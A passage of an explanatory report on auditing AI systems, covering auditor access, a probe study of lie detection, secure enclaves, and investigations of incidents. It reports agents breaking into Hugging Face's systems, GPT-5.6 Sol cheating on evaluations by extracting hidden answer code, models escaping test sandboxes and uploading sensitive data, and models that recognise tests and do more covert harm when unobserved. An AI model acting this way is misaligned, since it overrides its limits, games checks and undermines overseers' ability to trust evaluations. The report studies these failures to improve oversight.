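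Casper and colleagues show what auditors could do with more access, but they don't measure how many more faults auditors would find. They count attacks written or guided by people among the most effective against language models, and they say deep access is necessary but not sufficient for rigour.

### Why companies limit access

Companies worry most that someone will steal a model's weights or training methods, which a competitor could use to build something similar without paying for the research. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) gives several examples. In February 2023, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. US prosecutors have charged a former Google employee with stealing trade secrets about the data centres where Google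 trains its models. In 2025, OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have built its models partly from answers it had collected by querying OpenAI's.

These cases give only limited support for refusing auditors. DeepSeek would have needed only black-box access, and the Google case involved an employee. Meta did grant outsiders the access that led to the LLaMA leak, but it had let the weights leave its control, which an audit doesn't require. Hurel and colleagues wrote their report for RUSI, a British defence think tank, after workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google supported the project.

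Casper and colleagues suggest that companies may also refuse access because an audit might expose poor performance or careless risk management, which could damage their reputation or make them legally liable. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company that refuses is protecting a trade secret or hiding problems like these. In 2021, while lobbying over the EU's AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

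The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, endorses outside assessments "where appropriate" in its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which leaves companies plenty of discretion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes access to internal signals, source code and training data as highly limited. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports some improvement, including longer evaluations and access to some models' written reasoning, but outside evaluators still often work with information they can't verify.

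### Varying three resources at once

If a company limits access to its model, auditors might compensate with more queries or computing power. Goyal, Cen and Ho, of Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, tested this in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, published in November 2026. They measured performance on three audit tasks under many combinations of access, data and computing power.

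The researchers used probes in place of auditors. Each probe is a small neural network trained to estimate the answer to one audit question, such as whether a reply is a lie, from whatever the auditor is allowed to see. The researchers trained each probe on examples with known answers and scored it on examples not used in training. "Data" is the number of queries or transcripts available to the probe, and "compute" is the probe's size, which ranged from about 500 to 200,000 adjustable numbers.

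The researchers varied how much information from the neural network the probe received. A neural network works in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones for the next, and the last produces the output. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the output. At the next, it received the model's raw score for a decision, or a summary of the probabilities of the words in a reply. After that, the researchers revealed the internal layers one at a time, working back from the output towards the input.

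### Estimating a fairness gap

For the first task, the probe had to estimate the demographic parity gap between two groups in a classifier's decisions. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data and rewarded or penalised the gap to produce a wide range of values. The probe received 4 to 100 queries with the classifier's responses, half from each group.

More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was reasonably large. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

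Auditors can estimate the gap without looking inside the model, because it is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. The main difficulty is chance. Suppose a lender approves about half of each group. If auditors check 50 people per group, chance will typically shift the estimated gap by about 0.10. With 500 per group, the typical error falls to about 0.03.

The finding that larger probes do better is harder to apply to real audits, because the probes had to learn from examples how to subtract one average from another, which auditors can do without training anything. Some of the smallest probes also had to pass thousands of input numbers through layers only one or two units wide, so they were bound to do badly.

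### Detecting falsified answers

In the second task, the auditor asks for the model's response to one input, and a cheating developer supplies its response to another. For example, a lender asked about one applicant might report the decision for a similar applicant whom the model treated differently. The researchers built 1,500 small classifiers and chose each substitute input to be as close as possible to the original while receiving the opposite decision with a similar level of confidence.

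They scored the probes by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a probe rates a randomly chosen falsified answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.50 is no better than chance, and 1.00 means that the probe rates every falsified answer as more suspicious than every honest one.

With access only to the model's yes-or-no decisions, the probe had an AUROC of about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries, because those decisions retain no detail about the input. Adding the model's raw score raised the average AUROC by 0.08, and adding the internal layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it retains details of the input that later layers lose.

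These gains bring the average to only about 0.69. That average includes probes trained on a single query per model, which did little better than chance at any level of access. Adding queries helped up to about 100 per model, while making probes larger rarely helped beyond the smallest sizes.

The experiment is most relevant when a company reports internal signals to auditors without letting them run the model. Auditors who can run the version that customers use can repeat the query and compare the answers. A company might also fabricate the signals. Goyal and colleagues expect faking consistent signals across many layers to be harder than flipping a decision, but they did not test this, because their simulated cheats always reported genuine signals from the wrong input.

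### Detecting lies

The third task used four open-weight language models, whose weights anyone can download: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. A user asked each model whether a simple statement was true, and a separate instruction told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. When told to deceive, for example, Llama replied that Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, was a traditional dish. A reply counted as a lie only if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it normally got right. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instruction.

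The table gives the average AUROC across the four models for the largest probe.

| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Question and reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Also a summary of word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Also the internal layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Also five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and the same layer. The deeper layers added little, and making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when it had 3,000 transcripts.

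The auditor has to choose a score above which a reply counts as a lie, and the probe's accuracy depends on that choice, so an AUROC of 0.98 does not mean that 98% of its verdicts are right. If the scores for lies and honest replies follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 90% of lies will also flag about 5% of honest replies. Most of the flagged replies will then be honest if lies are as rare as disclosures were in the shop's test.

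### Lies of an unfamiliar kind

The researchers then tested the same probes on three kinds of lie that the probes had not been trained on. In the first, a model denied knowing the answer to a dangerous question after the user had stated a harmful purpose. In the second, it deliberately chose the wrong answer to a similar multiple-choice question. In the third, a model described itself falsely, as when Gemma claimed to be selfish.

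When the probes used all the layers and 3,000 transcripts, their average AUROC fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on unfamiliar ones. The probe for Qwen still scored 0.87 on denials of knowledge, but the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47 on wrong multiple-choice answers, which is no better than guessing.

More access sometimes lowered the probes' scores. On the multiple-choice lies, the probe for Llama scored 0.57 with access to the reply and its word probabilities, but 0.49 with access to all the layers. For probes with access to at least one internal layer, going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts also lowered the average score on unfamiliar lies by 0.015 to 0.028. Larger probes scored slightly higher.

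A plausible explanation is that the probes had partly learned to detect that a model had been told to lie, rather than the lie itself. Llama's results fit this explanation, because its probe's performance fell least on false self-descriptions, which can also follow an instruction to lie. An auditor who tested such a detector only on familiar lies would report nearly perfect performance and might then use it on a model whose lies it cannot detect at all.

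### Exchanging one resource for another

Two resources are exchangeable when an auditor can replace some of one with more of the other and do equally well. The researchers look for this by plotting a level curve, a line through all the combinations of resources that produce the same score. If the curve runs from little access and many queries to more access and few queries, auditors can make up for limited access with more queries. If extra access never improves the score, they have no reason to ask for it.

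In lie detection on Mistral, the probe scored 0.85 with 100 transcripts and one internal layer, and 0.86 with 1,000 transcripts and no internal layers. An auditor refused access to the layer could therefore make up for it with about ten times as many transcripts. More transcripts did not make up for it on Qwen, where the score was 0.98 with 100 transcripts and one layer, but only 0.88 with 3,000 transcripts and no layers. For falsified answers, no number of queries made up for seeing only the decisions.

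A regulator could use results like these to set requirements for each type of audit. A fairness audit might need a guaranteed number of queries but no internal signals, while a check for lies might need access to one internal layer, which a company could provide without handing over the weights. But Mistral and Qwen differ so much that a requirement based on one model could be wrong for another.

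These numbers are not yet a sound basis for a rule. Two tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs each, and the third used four language models and one set of benchmark transcripts. All the training examples came with correct answers, which auditors of a real system seldom have. The study also did not vary access to weights or training data, or let auditors choose each query based on the previous reply. Its finding that computing power matters little for detecting lies applies to the size of the probe. It does not justify cutting the budget for automated attacks, where adaptive searches have found far more failures than fixed prompts.

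Goyal and colleagues also describe their results as lower bounds, because a better method might achieve more with the same resources. The black-box lie detector could probably be improved, since it received each question and reply as a compressed tally of words, without their order. Almost anyone who can read the sentence and look up Bishkek would spot the lie. The internal signals were compressed too. When the researchers gave a simpler statistical method the full signals from one layer, it scored between 0.994 and 1.000 on the four models. Better methods could therefore improve both kinds of audit, and nobody knows whether the gap between them would grow or shrink.

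### When black-box tools do better

These results seem to conflict with AuditBench, where an automated investigator found more planted faults with tools that sent varied prompts than with tools that read internal signals. In the 2025 auditing game, however, the only human team without access to the weights and training data was also the only one that failed.

Much of the difference comes from the task. Goyal and colleagues trained each probe on labelled examples of the specific thing it had to detect. The AuditBench investigator was told only that the model had a fault and had to identify it. Trying a wide range of prompts helps with that search because the model may show the fault openly in its responses, whereas internal signals still have to be interpreted. The successful teams in the 2025 game also had the training data, so their success doesn't show how much the internal signals contributed.

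Extra access can hurt an audit, even though auditors are free to ignore it, because they have limited time and can be misled. The AuditBench investigator asked fewer questions when it had Petri's summaries, and Goyal and colleagues' probes learned details of the internal signals that didn't carry over to other lies. Even at detecting deception, white-box probes only weakly outperformed black-box ones in earlier work that Goyal and colleagues cite.

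A sensible audit might therefore begin with varied prompts to find suspicious behaviour, then use internal signals or further training to test a specific suspicion. Auditors who rely on a trained detector should also test it on kinds of failure that were not in its training data.

### On-site work and remote access

Auditors can study a model closely without taking a copy. Most simply, they can work in a secure room at the company. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Some developers have also begun to host embedded evaluators, who work inside the company.

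Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, also prefer on-site work but consider it hard to arrange across borders, because AI has no equivalent of the nuclear agency and governments may suspect foreign auditors of spying. They suggest voluntary visits for now, along with secure ways to work remotely.

Auditors can get de facto white-box access remotely, through a research interface to the company's computers. The company has to be careful about what the interface returns, because some combinations of internal signals would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. It might refuse a request for that reason or use the risk as a pretext, so Casper and colleagues propose a procedure for settling such disputes. Auditors can also develop their tests on a mock model and send them to the company to run on the real one. They then need proof that the company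 used the right model, and Tlaie and Farrell suggest checking a digital fingerprint of the model file.

A secure enclave protects both the auditor's test data and the developer's model. It is a section of a computer whose hardware keeps data encrypted in memory, so that even the machine's operator can't read them. In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell considered enclaves the most promising way to keep the inputs to an audit private, but didn't know whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a pilot in which AVERI (an institute that studies AI auditing), Google, Singapore's AI safety institute and two other organisations tested a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on part of a private benchmark inside an enclave. The enclave hid the questions from Google and the model's weights from the evaluators.

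Hiding the questions also makes it harder for a company to prepare for them, as Meta did when it learned the Japanese regulators' search terms. However, the pilot used benchmark questions, so it doesn't show that auditors could do a full white-box analysis the same way. The enclave also ran on Google's own cloud service, so the evaluators had to trust the hardware to keep Google out.

Other cryptographic methods are further from practical use. Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on data without decrypting them, but Tlaie and Farrell judged it far from ready for modern language models. With a zero-knowledge proof, a company can prove that its model meets a stated criterion without revealing the model. Tlaie and Farrell did not know whether such proofs would work for the largest models. A proof also covers only the criterion that somebody thought to state.

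Contracts and professional rules can reduce the remaining risk. Financial auditors routinely sign confidentiality agreements, and US law restricts their conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues argue that such rules could make auditors no more likely than employees to leak secrets, and point out that AI companies regularly try to recruit each other's researchers. Tlaie and Farrell add that confidentiality terms must not weaken protections for whistleblowers.

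Hurel and colleagues rated the risks of different kinds of access. They consider permission to change a model's internals the most dangerous, because someone could remove its safeguards or insert a hidden trigger. Black-box queries carry less risk overall, though a determined user can still copy some of a model's abilities by collecting its answers. They based the ratings on expert judgement, published research and reported incidents, and call them indicative.

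Fine-tuning requires the most dangerous kind of access, but it is also one of the best ways to uncover a model's hidden abilities. If auditors fine-tune an isolated copy and the company deletes it afterwards, their changes can't reach customers. The copy needs protection until then, because a thief would get a model with weakened safeguards. Hurel and colleagues recommend measures such as logging every session and making auditors' credentials expire automatically. When they published their report in May 2026, there was no international standard for giving auditors access, and companies were deciding case by case.

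## Evidence from incidents, fault reports and published audits

Experiments can only find failures that can occur under the conditions researchers choose. Records from systems in use can contain failures that nobody expected, such as Meta's assistant giving away Instagram accounts through password resets. These records also show how long a failure went unnoticed. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI learned only about a week later that its own agents were responsible.

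Incident and fault reports are harder to interpret than experimental results. Nobody set the conditions in advance, people rarely report the times a system worked, and the company whose system failed usually holds the evidence.

### Outside tests of frontier models

Most outside assessments rely on public information and products, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. Auditors with more access usually work under private contracts, and the developer can influence what they examine, when they examine it and what they publish.

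METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, describes the conditions of its evaluations in its reports. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 11 model evaluations published between January 2025 and September 2026. METR did eight of them in partnership with the developer. The other three covered the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, without the developers' involvement. METR takes no payment for this work, though companies give it free access to their models.

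In November 2025, METR concluded in a report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that six more months of development at the usual pace would pose little risk of AI automating AI research or operating beyond human control. The conclusion relied partly on OpenAI's statements that it had not suppressed the relevant abilities, had not directly trained the model to hide bad intentions in its written reasoning, and had shared every technique known to improve the results drastically. METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them, as auditors at the lowest AI Assurance Level generally do.

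When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided a version with fewer restrictions and let the testers read the model's raw reasoning. The main difficulty was scoring. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Some models cheat, for instance by extracting hidden code that contains the expected answer, and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same software.

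The time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, as it usually does, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Leaving out the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, counting cheating as success instead of failure had only raised the estimate from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes. METR did not consider any of the new figures reliable. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based instead on the general trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

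OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text of both reports. METR says that, by informal agreement, the June review only checked for confidential information, and that METR did not change its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

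### Checking a company's argument

Auditors can also check a developer's argument for its models' safety. Anthropic publishes such arguments in risk reports. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared unredacted drafts and answered follow-up questions with further unpublished evidence.

Anthropic's report of February 2026 argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found the report's evidence inadequate but accepted its conclusion because of other evidence, including METR's own tests. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's sample size and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists some of the private material METR used, such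 as answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of an earlier report.

A verdict that the conclusion is right but the evidence is inadequate is more useful than a simple pass. Anthropic's survey might have produced the same reassuring result for a more dangerous model, and a reader who saw only the conclusion would not have known that.

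METR's next review took far more work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

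Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic allowed METR to publish its main conclusions but, according to the report, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

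The assessment also showed how much the public version of a risk report can leave out. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it did not show how close the estimate was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

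### The Hugging Face investigation

After the July breach, OpenAI let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, work at its offices for six days to study what its agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the conditions of their work in detail.

The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate, including which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why. OpenAI requested the question about whether the benchmark had contributed, and set the period to be covered, from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators did not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned fixes were adequate. Their report therefore helps to explain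 the incident but gives customers little basis for judging whether something similar will happen again.

OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit, during which the investigators worked with a small set of transcripts that the company had selected and asked how it had chosen them. OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually supplied about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators say that each return visit substantially deepened their understanding and led them to revise the report. If they had stopped after two days, their report would have been weaker, and readers could not have known what was missing.

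The investigators could not query the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, so its own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable precaution for a model that had just taken part in a break-in, but it prevented the investigators from testing their explanations by rerunning the model under different conditions. They also had to ask OpenAI for data from its infrastructure because they could not retrieve it themselves.

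The investigators checked whether their data were complete by picking 100 messages at random and trying to trace each to a transcript. They estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' relevant activity. Some of the activity records were unreliable.

Three investigators could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI. The AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages and made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, including leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the incident, so it was analysing the conduct of other copies of itself. The investigators did not catch it lying, but said they might not have noticed if it had. They also said the work would have been impossible in the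 time without AI. A model from another company might have been safer, but OpenAI would then have had to let its transcripts leave its own systems.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. For example, it allowed the investigators to quote only 30 passages of the agents' reasoning, whereas their private report had quoted more than 100. The investigators say that, apart from the redactions noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

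OpenAI published its own report on the same day. It covered a longer period, but Forlini notes that it left out the prompt OpenAI's researchers had given the agents. The outside investigators had not seen this report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their task. Their independent account covered only a few days in July, so readers had to rely on OpenAI for much of what happened before and after.

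According to METR, about 95% of the agents ran a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's June test had covered only GPT-5.6 Sol. Even a careful auditor who examines each product before release can still miss a company's most troublesome model.

### Faults in the test itself

The breach began during a benchmark test of the agents' hacking skills. The benchmark's makers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the way the tasks require. METR concluded that impossible tasks had encouraged the agents to look for ways to cheat.

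AISI describes a similar incident in a cybersecurity test that its staff had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's test infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage and leaked no information. In an August 2026 report, AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 cybersecurity test runs, according to Forkast. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has also disclosed incidents in which agents escaped closed-off test environments, and that METR has documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies.

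A faulty test can produce a wrong score. When METR reviewed some of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's failures, it found seven tasks that were broken or unclear. Excluding them raised the model's estimated time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR warned that this correction was biased because it had checked only failed attempts, so a broken task that let the model pass too easily would have stayed in the results.

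Auditors therefore need to check their own set-up before they start. They can confirm that each task is solvable by running a known solution to it. They can also try to reach a harmless outside address from inside the isolated test machine, and confirm that the attempt fails and that somebody receives an alert. The online shop's auditors use a copy of the assistant with fictitious orders, but if that copy is still connected to the real mail server, a successful attack could send messages to real customers.

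The monitor used to detect cheating during a test also needs checking. AISI ran its cheating monitor on examples that staff had found by hand to estimate how many it missed. AISI reports its counts of cheating as lower bounds.

### Reporting faults

People who have no contract with the developer also find faults, but many never report them. Longpre and Appel give several reasons in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. A company's terms of service may forbid "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection, so a researcher who reports a fault may be admitting to a breach of contract. Researchers are often unsure what to report and to whom, and many companies offer only an email address. A fault in one model often exists in others too, but a researcher may tell only one developer.

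Longpre and Appel summarise a proposal they published with 32 other authors in 2025. Researchers would report faults on a standard form, giving the system, the time, a description of the fault, how to reproduce it and which policies it violates. If the fault lies in what a model writes, they would also state how often relevant prompts produce it. Companies would promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow published rules. A coordination centre would pass each report to everyone affected, including developers of similar models and businesses that have built products on them. The centre would be particularly useful when a fault affects many companies, because publishing the fault before they have all fixed it could help attackers.

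The standard report borrows from software security practice and from organisations such as the AI Incident Database and the AI Vulnerability Database. Some companies also run bounty schemes, which pay outsiders for finding faults, but in 2025 the schemes that covered AI often accepted only security flaws. Under such a rule, a researcher could be paid for extracting a customer's address from a shop's AI assistant but not for showing that the assistant gives dangerous advice about a faulty heater.

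Legal duties to report can be narrow too. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents". *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* explains that the law limits these to cases involving death, bodily injury or catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation, so it did not require a report of the Hugging Face breach. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to systematically log their agents' misbehaviour and investigate the most serious cases in depth, ideally with independent researchers.

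### Why a count of reports is not a failure rate

The number of reports depends on how many people use a system, how often it fails, and how many of those failures people notice and report. The following figures are invented.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B | Assistant B with a bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses in a month | 10 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| True failure rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
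| Failures | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share that people report | 5% | 2% | 10% |
| Reports | 50 | 20 | 100 |

A regulator who ranked companies by the number of fault reports would penalise popular products and companies that encourage reporting. Suppose assistant A fails a tenth as often as assistant B but attracts more reports because it has many more users. If B's owner then starts paying for reports, B's count might rise fivefold without any change in the assistant.

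Forkast reports that 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions in AISI's figures came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts alone do not show that Mythos 5 misbehaves more often, because it may have had more of the 122 runs. The 19 actions also occurred in only 10 runs, so a few runs may account for most of them.

Replaying real conversations is one way to estimate how often a model misbehaves. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes how OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model and had GPT-5.6 Sol respond instead. In about 1 in 400 coding tasks from OpenAI's employees, the new model did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service. At that rate, an engineer who gave it 20 such tasks a day would see such behavior about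 once a month.

That rate is far more informative than a list of incidents, and OpenAI obtained it before release. But OpenAI's employees may set different tasks from other customers and write clearer instructions. The rate also depends on how a judge decides what a reasonable user would object to. If the judge wrongly flagged even 0.1% of acceptable tasks, those errors would make up a large part of the rate.

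### Whether audits prevent later failures

Reported failures might fall after an audit because the company fixed something, because fewer people used the product or because people stopped complaining. They might also rise, since an audit can make staff more alert. To isolate an audit's effect, researchers would need to measure failure rates in the same way before and after, at both audited companies and similar unaudited ones.

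The published audits mostly record faults found and documents corrected. For example, after reviewing the February risk report, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. METR's *Updates* lists two exercises, published in March and October 2026, in which outside testers spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. Fixing them plausibly prevents some failures, but the number of vulnerabilities found cannot show how many failures are prevented.

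An accurate finding may also fail to prevent harm, because a published warning protects people only if somebody acts on it in time. METR reported GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating on 26 June, and within three weeks copies of the model had taken part in the Hugging Face breach. This does not prove that outside tests are useless, particularly as another model did most of the damage and METR had focused more on what GPT-5.6 Sol could do than on what it tended to do.

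Legal audit requirements could provide better evidence. New York City requires audits of hiring algorithms, and hiring decisions produce outcomes that researchers can count. Researchers could measure the gap in selection rates between groups before and after employers' first audits, and compare the change with that at similar employers outside the city. They would also have to follow employers that abandoned their algorithm or never published an audit, because counting only those that published good results would make the law appear more effective than it was.

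### Models that recognise a test

A test result may not carry over to real use if the model detects the test and behaves differently. In 2025, when testers checked whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 would flatter users about politics, the model replied that it would prefer the testers to be honest about what was happening (Fortune, 2025).

Newer models often recognise tests without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI's results from Anthropic's system card (technical report) for Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified tests 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Transformer reports that Apollo Research, another outside tester, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less than GPT-5.5 did. The Opus 4.6 figures suggest that auditors should not assume GPT-5.6 Sol is worse at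 recognising tests, because it may recognise them without writing it down.

A detection rate such as 80% also needs a false-alarm rate, because a model that took every conversation for a test would score 100%. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 study in which leading models distinguished tests from real use almost as well as people did, but overestimated how often they were being tested. A model that often mistakes real use for a test may behave well in both, so it is less dangerous than one that tells them apart accurately and behaves worse when it believes nobody is checking.

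Some experiments suggest that models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of being tested and less when they added it. If that is typical, ordinary tests underestimate how much covert harm models do. Apollo Research (2026), where Hobbhahn works, argues that outside testers need white-box access so that they can alter a model's internal signals during a test. Apollo would benefit from such access, but its argument is sound because reading a model's replies does not let auditors remove a suspicion it never mentions.

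When models can recognise tests, improvements in their behaviour are also hard to interpret. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and disclosed GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour, because this suggested that the company would notice something worse. METR might become more worried if the next model appears much better behaved, because that model may have learned to evade the monitoring.

### Models that recognise the tester

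The auditor's name can also affect the result. In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, working with the non-profit lab Transluce, reported an experiment in which they changed only who the user appeared to be. They worked mainly in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which passes the user's email address to the model. They supplied this address and a short memory file giving the person's name and occupation.

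The experiment used 280 identities in four equal groups: prominent people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. For each identity, the researchers gave Claude 100 items on each of four tasks. Claude had to predict its own behaviour in an ethical dilemma, estimate its chance of solving a hard problem, grade an answer, and respond to a request that might be harmful.

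The average effects were small. With prominent AI people, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said and 1.5 points less confident of solving the problem. It also gave slightly lower grades and reasoned more often before answering. Its overall refusal rate hardly changed.

Some individuals had much larger effects. Compared with requests from ordinary users, Claude treated borderline requests as suspicious 7.3 points less often when they came from Amanda Askell, who leads the training of its character at Anthropic, and 14 points more often when they came from the linguist Emily Bender. An audit under a well-known researcher's name could therefore make a model look more or less willing to help with harmful requests than it is with the public.

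Zhong and colleagues then compared how 24 models from several companies responded to Askell and to ordinary users. Askell's name lowered the model's confidence in its own behaviour in 22 of them, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. Reading the models' reasoning would seldom have exposed this, because Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the user's identity in 30% of its reasoning and the latest Claude and GPT models did so in less than 3%.

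These tasks were short, and the researchers found nothing clearly harmful in how the models adapted. Auditors can easily test for the effect by repeating part of an audit from ordinary accounts with unremarkable names and comparing the results with those from their own accounts.

### Sampling real use

Another response is to look at what the model does for real users. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that auditors cannot rely on test environments alone and must find a way to sample the model's behaviour when it does not detect that they are observing it. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on the identity experiment, replies that random samples of real interactions don't "let you anticipate new problems before they happen".

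Chiodo is right that sampling real conversations directly addresses the problem of models recognising tests. The model has no test to recognise, as long as it can't detect the sampling. Auditors can also use the sample to estimate a failure rate, because it comes from the mix of requests that customers send. But they need large samples for rare failures, and someone has to protect the privacy of the people whose conversations they read.

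Steinhardt's objection applies mainly to attacks and uses that do not exist yet. Replaying old conversations through a new model, as OpenAI did, gives some warning before release, but those conversations contain only what people have already tried. If nobody has thought of hiding instructions in white text by January, a sample of that month's emails won't show the shop's auditors what the assistant does when somebody tries it in February. They will need a deliberate test to find out.

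## What auditors and evaluators say they lack

To run that test, the shop's auditors need someone who can write the attack, time to try it, and a copy of the assistant to try it on. Several groups of researchers have studied what auditors lack, mostly by asking them.

### Two trial audits and six experts

Kim and colleagues ran into some of the obstacles themselves. In their two trial audits, they interviewed four people who had worked on the private firm's document-tagging tool and seven involved with the public agency's housing tool. They also asked six experts about the method: three from large financial companies, two lawyers from the car industry and a director of a non-profit. They recruited the experts through professional contacts, industry organisations and forwarded invitations. This is a common way to reach a small profession, but it probably attracts people who already think outside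 audits are worthwhile.

Both groups said they lacked standards. In some organisations, each team leader decided what to document. Others had company-wide rules but kept them private, so outside auditors had no public standard to measure a system against.

The method calls for data, code and test results as well as interviews, but in the trials the researchers only conducted interviews. They therefore mainly tested the part of the method that depends on people's memories, and some of the people who knew the most had left. Three successive teams had worked on the housing tool, and a staff member who used it struggled to answer questions about work done long before.

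The interviews still revealed a failure that no attack on the software would have found. Managers had pushed for the document-tagging tool to show that the firm was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was feasible. Nobody had adequately consulted the intended users, who received the tool poorly, and the firm never deployed it. But the staff gave this account knowing that the project had failed, and an auditor who had interviewed them at the start might have heard a more hopeful one.

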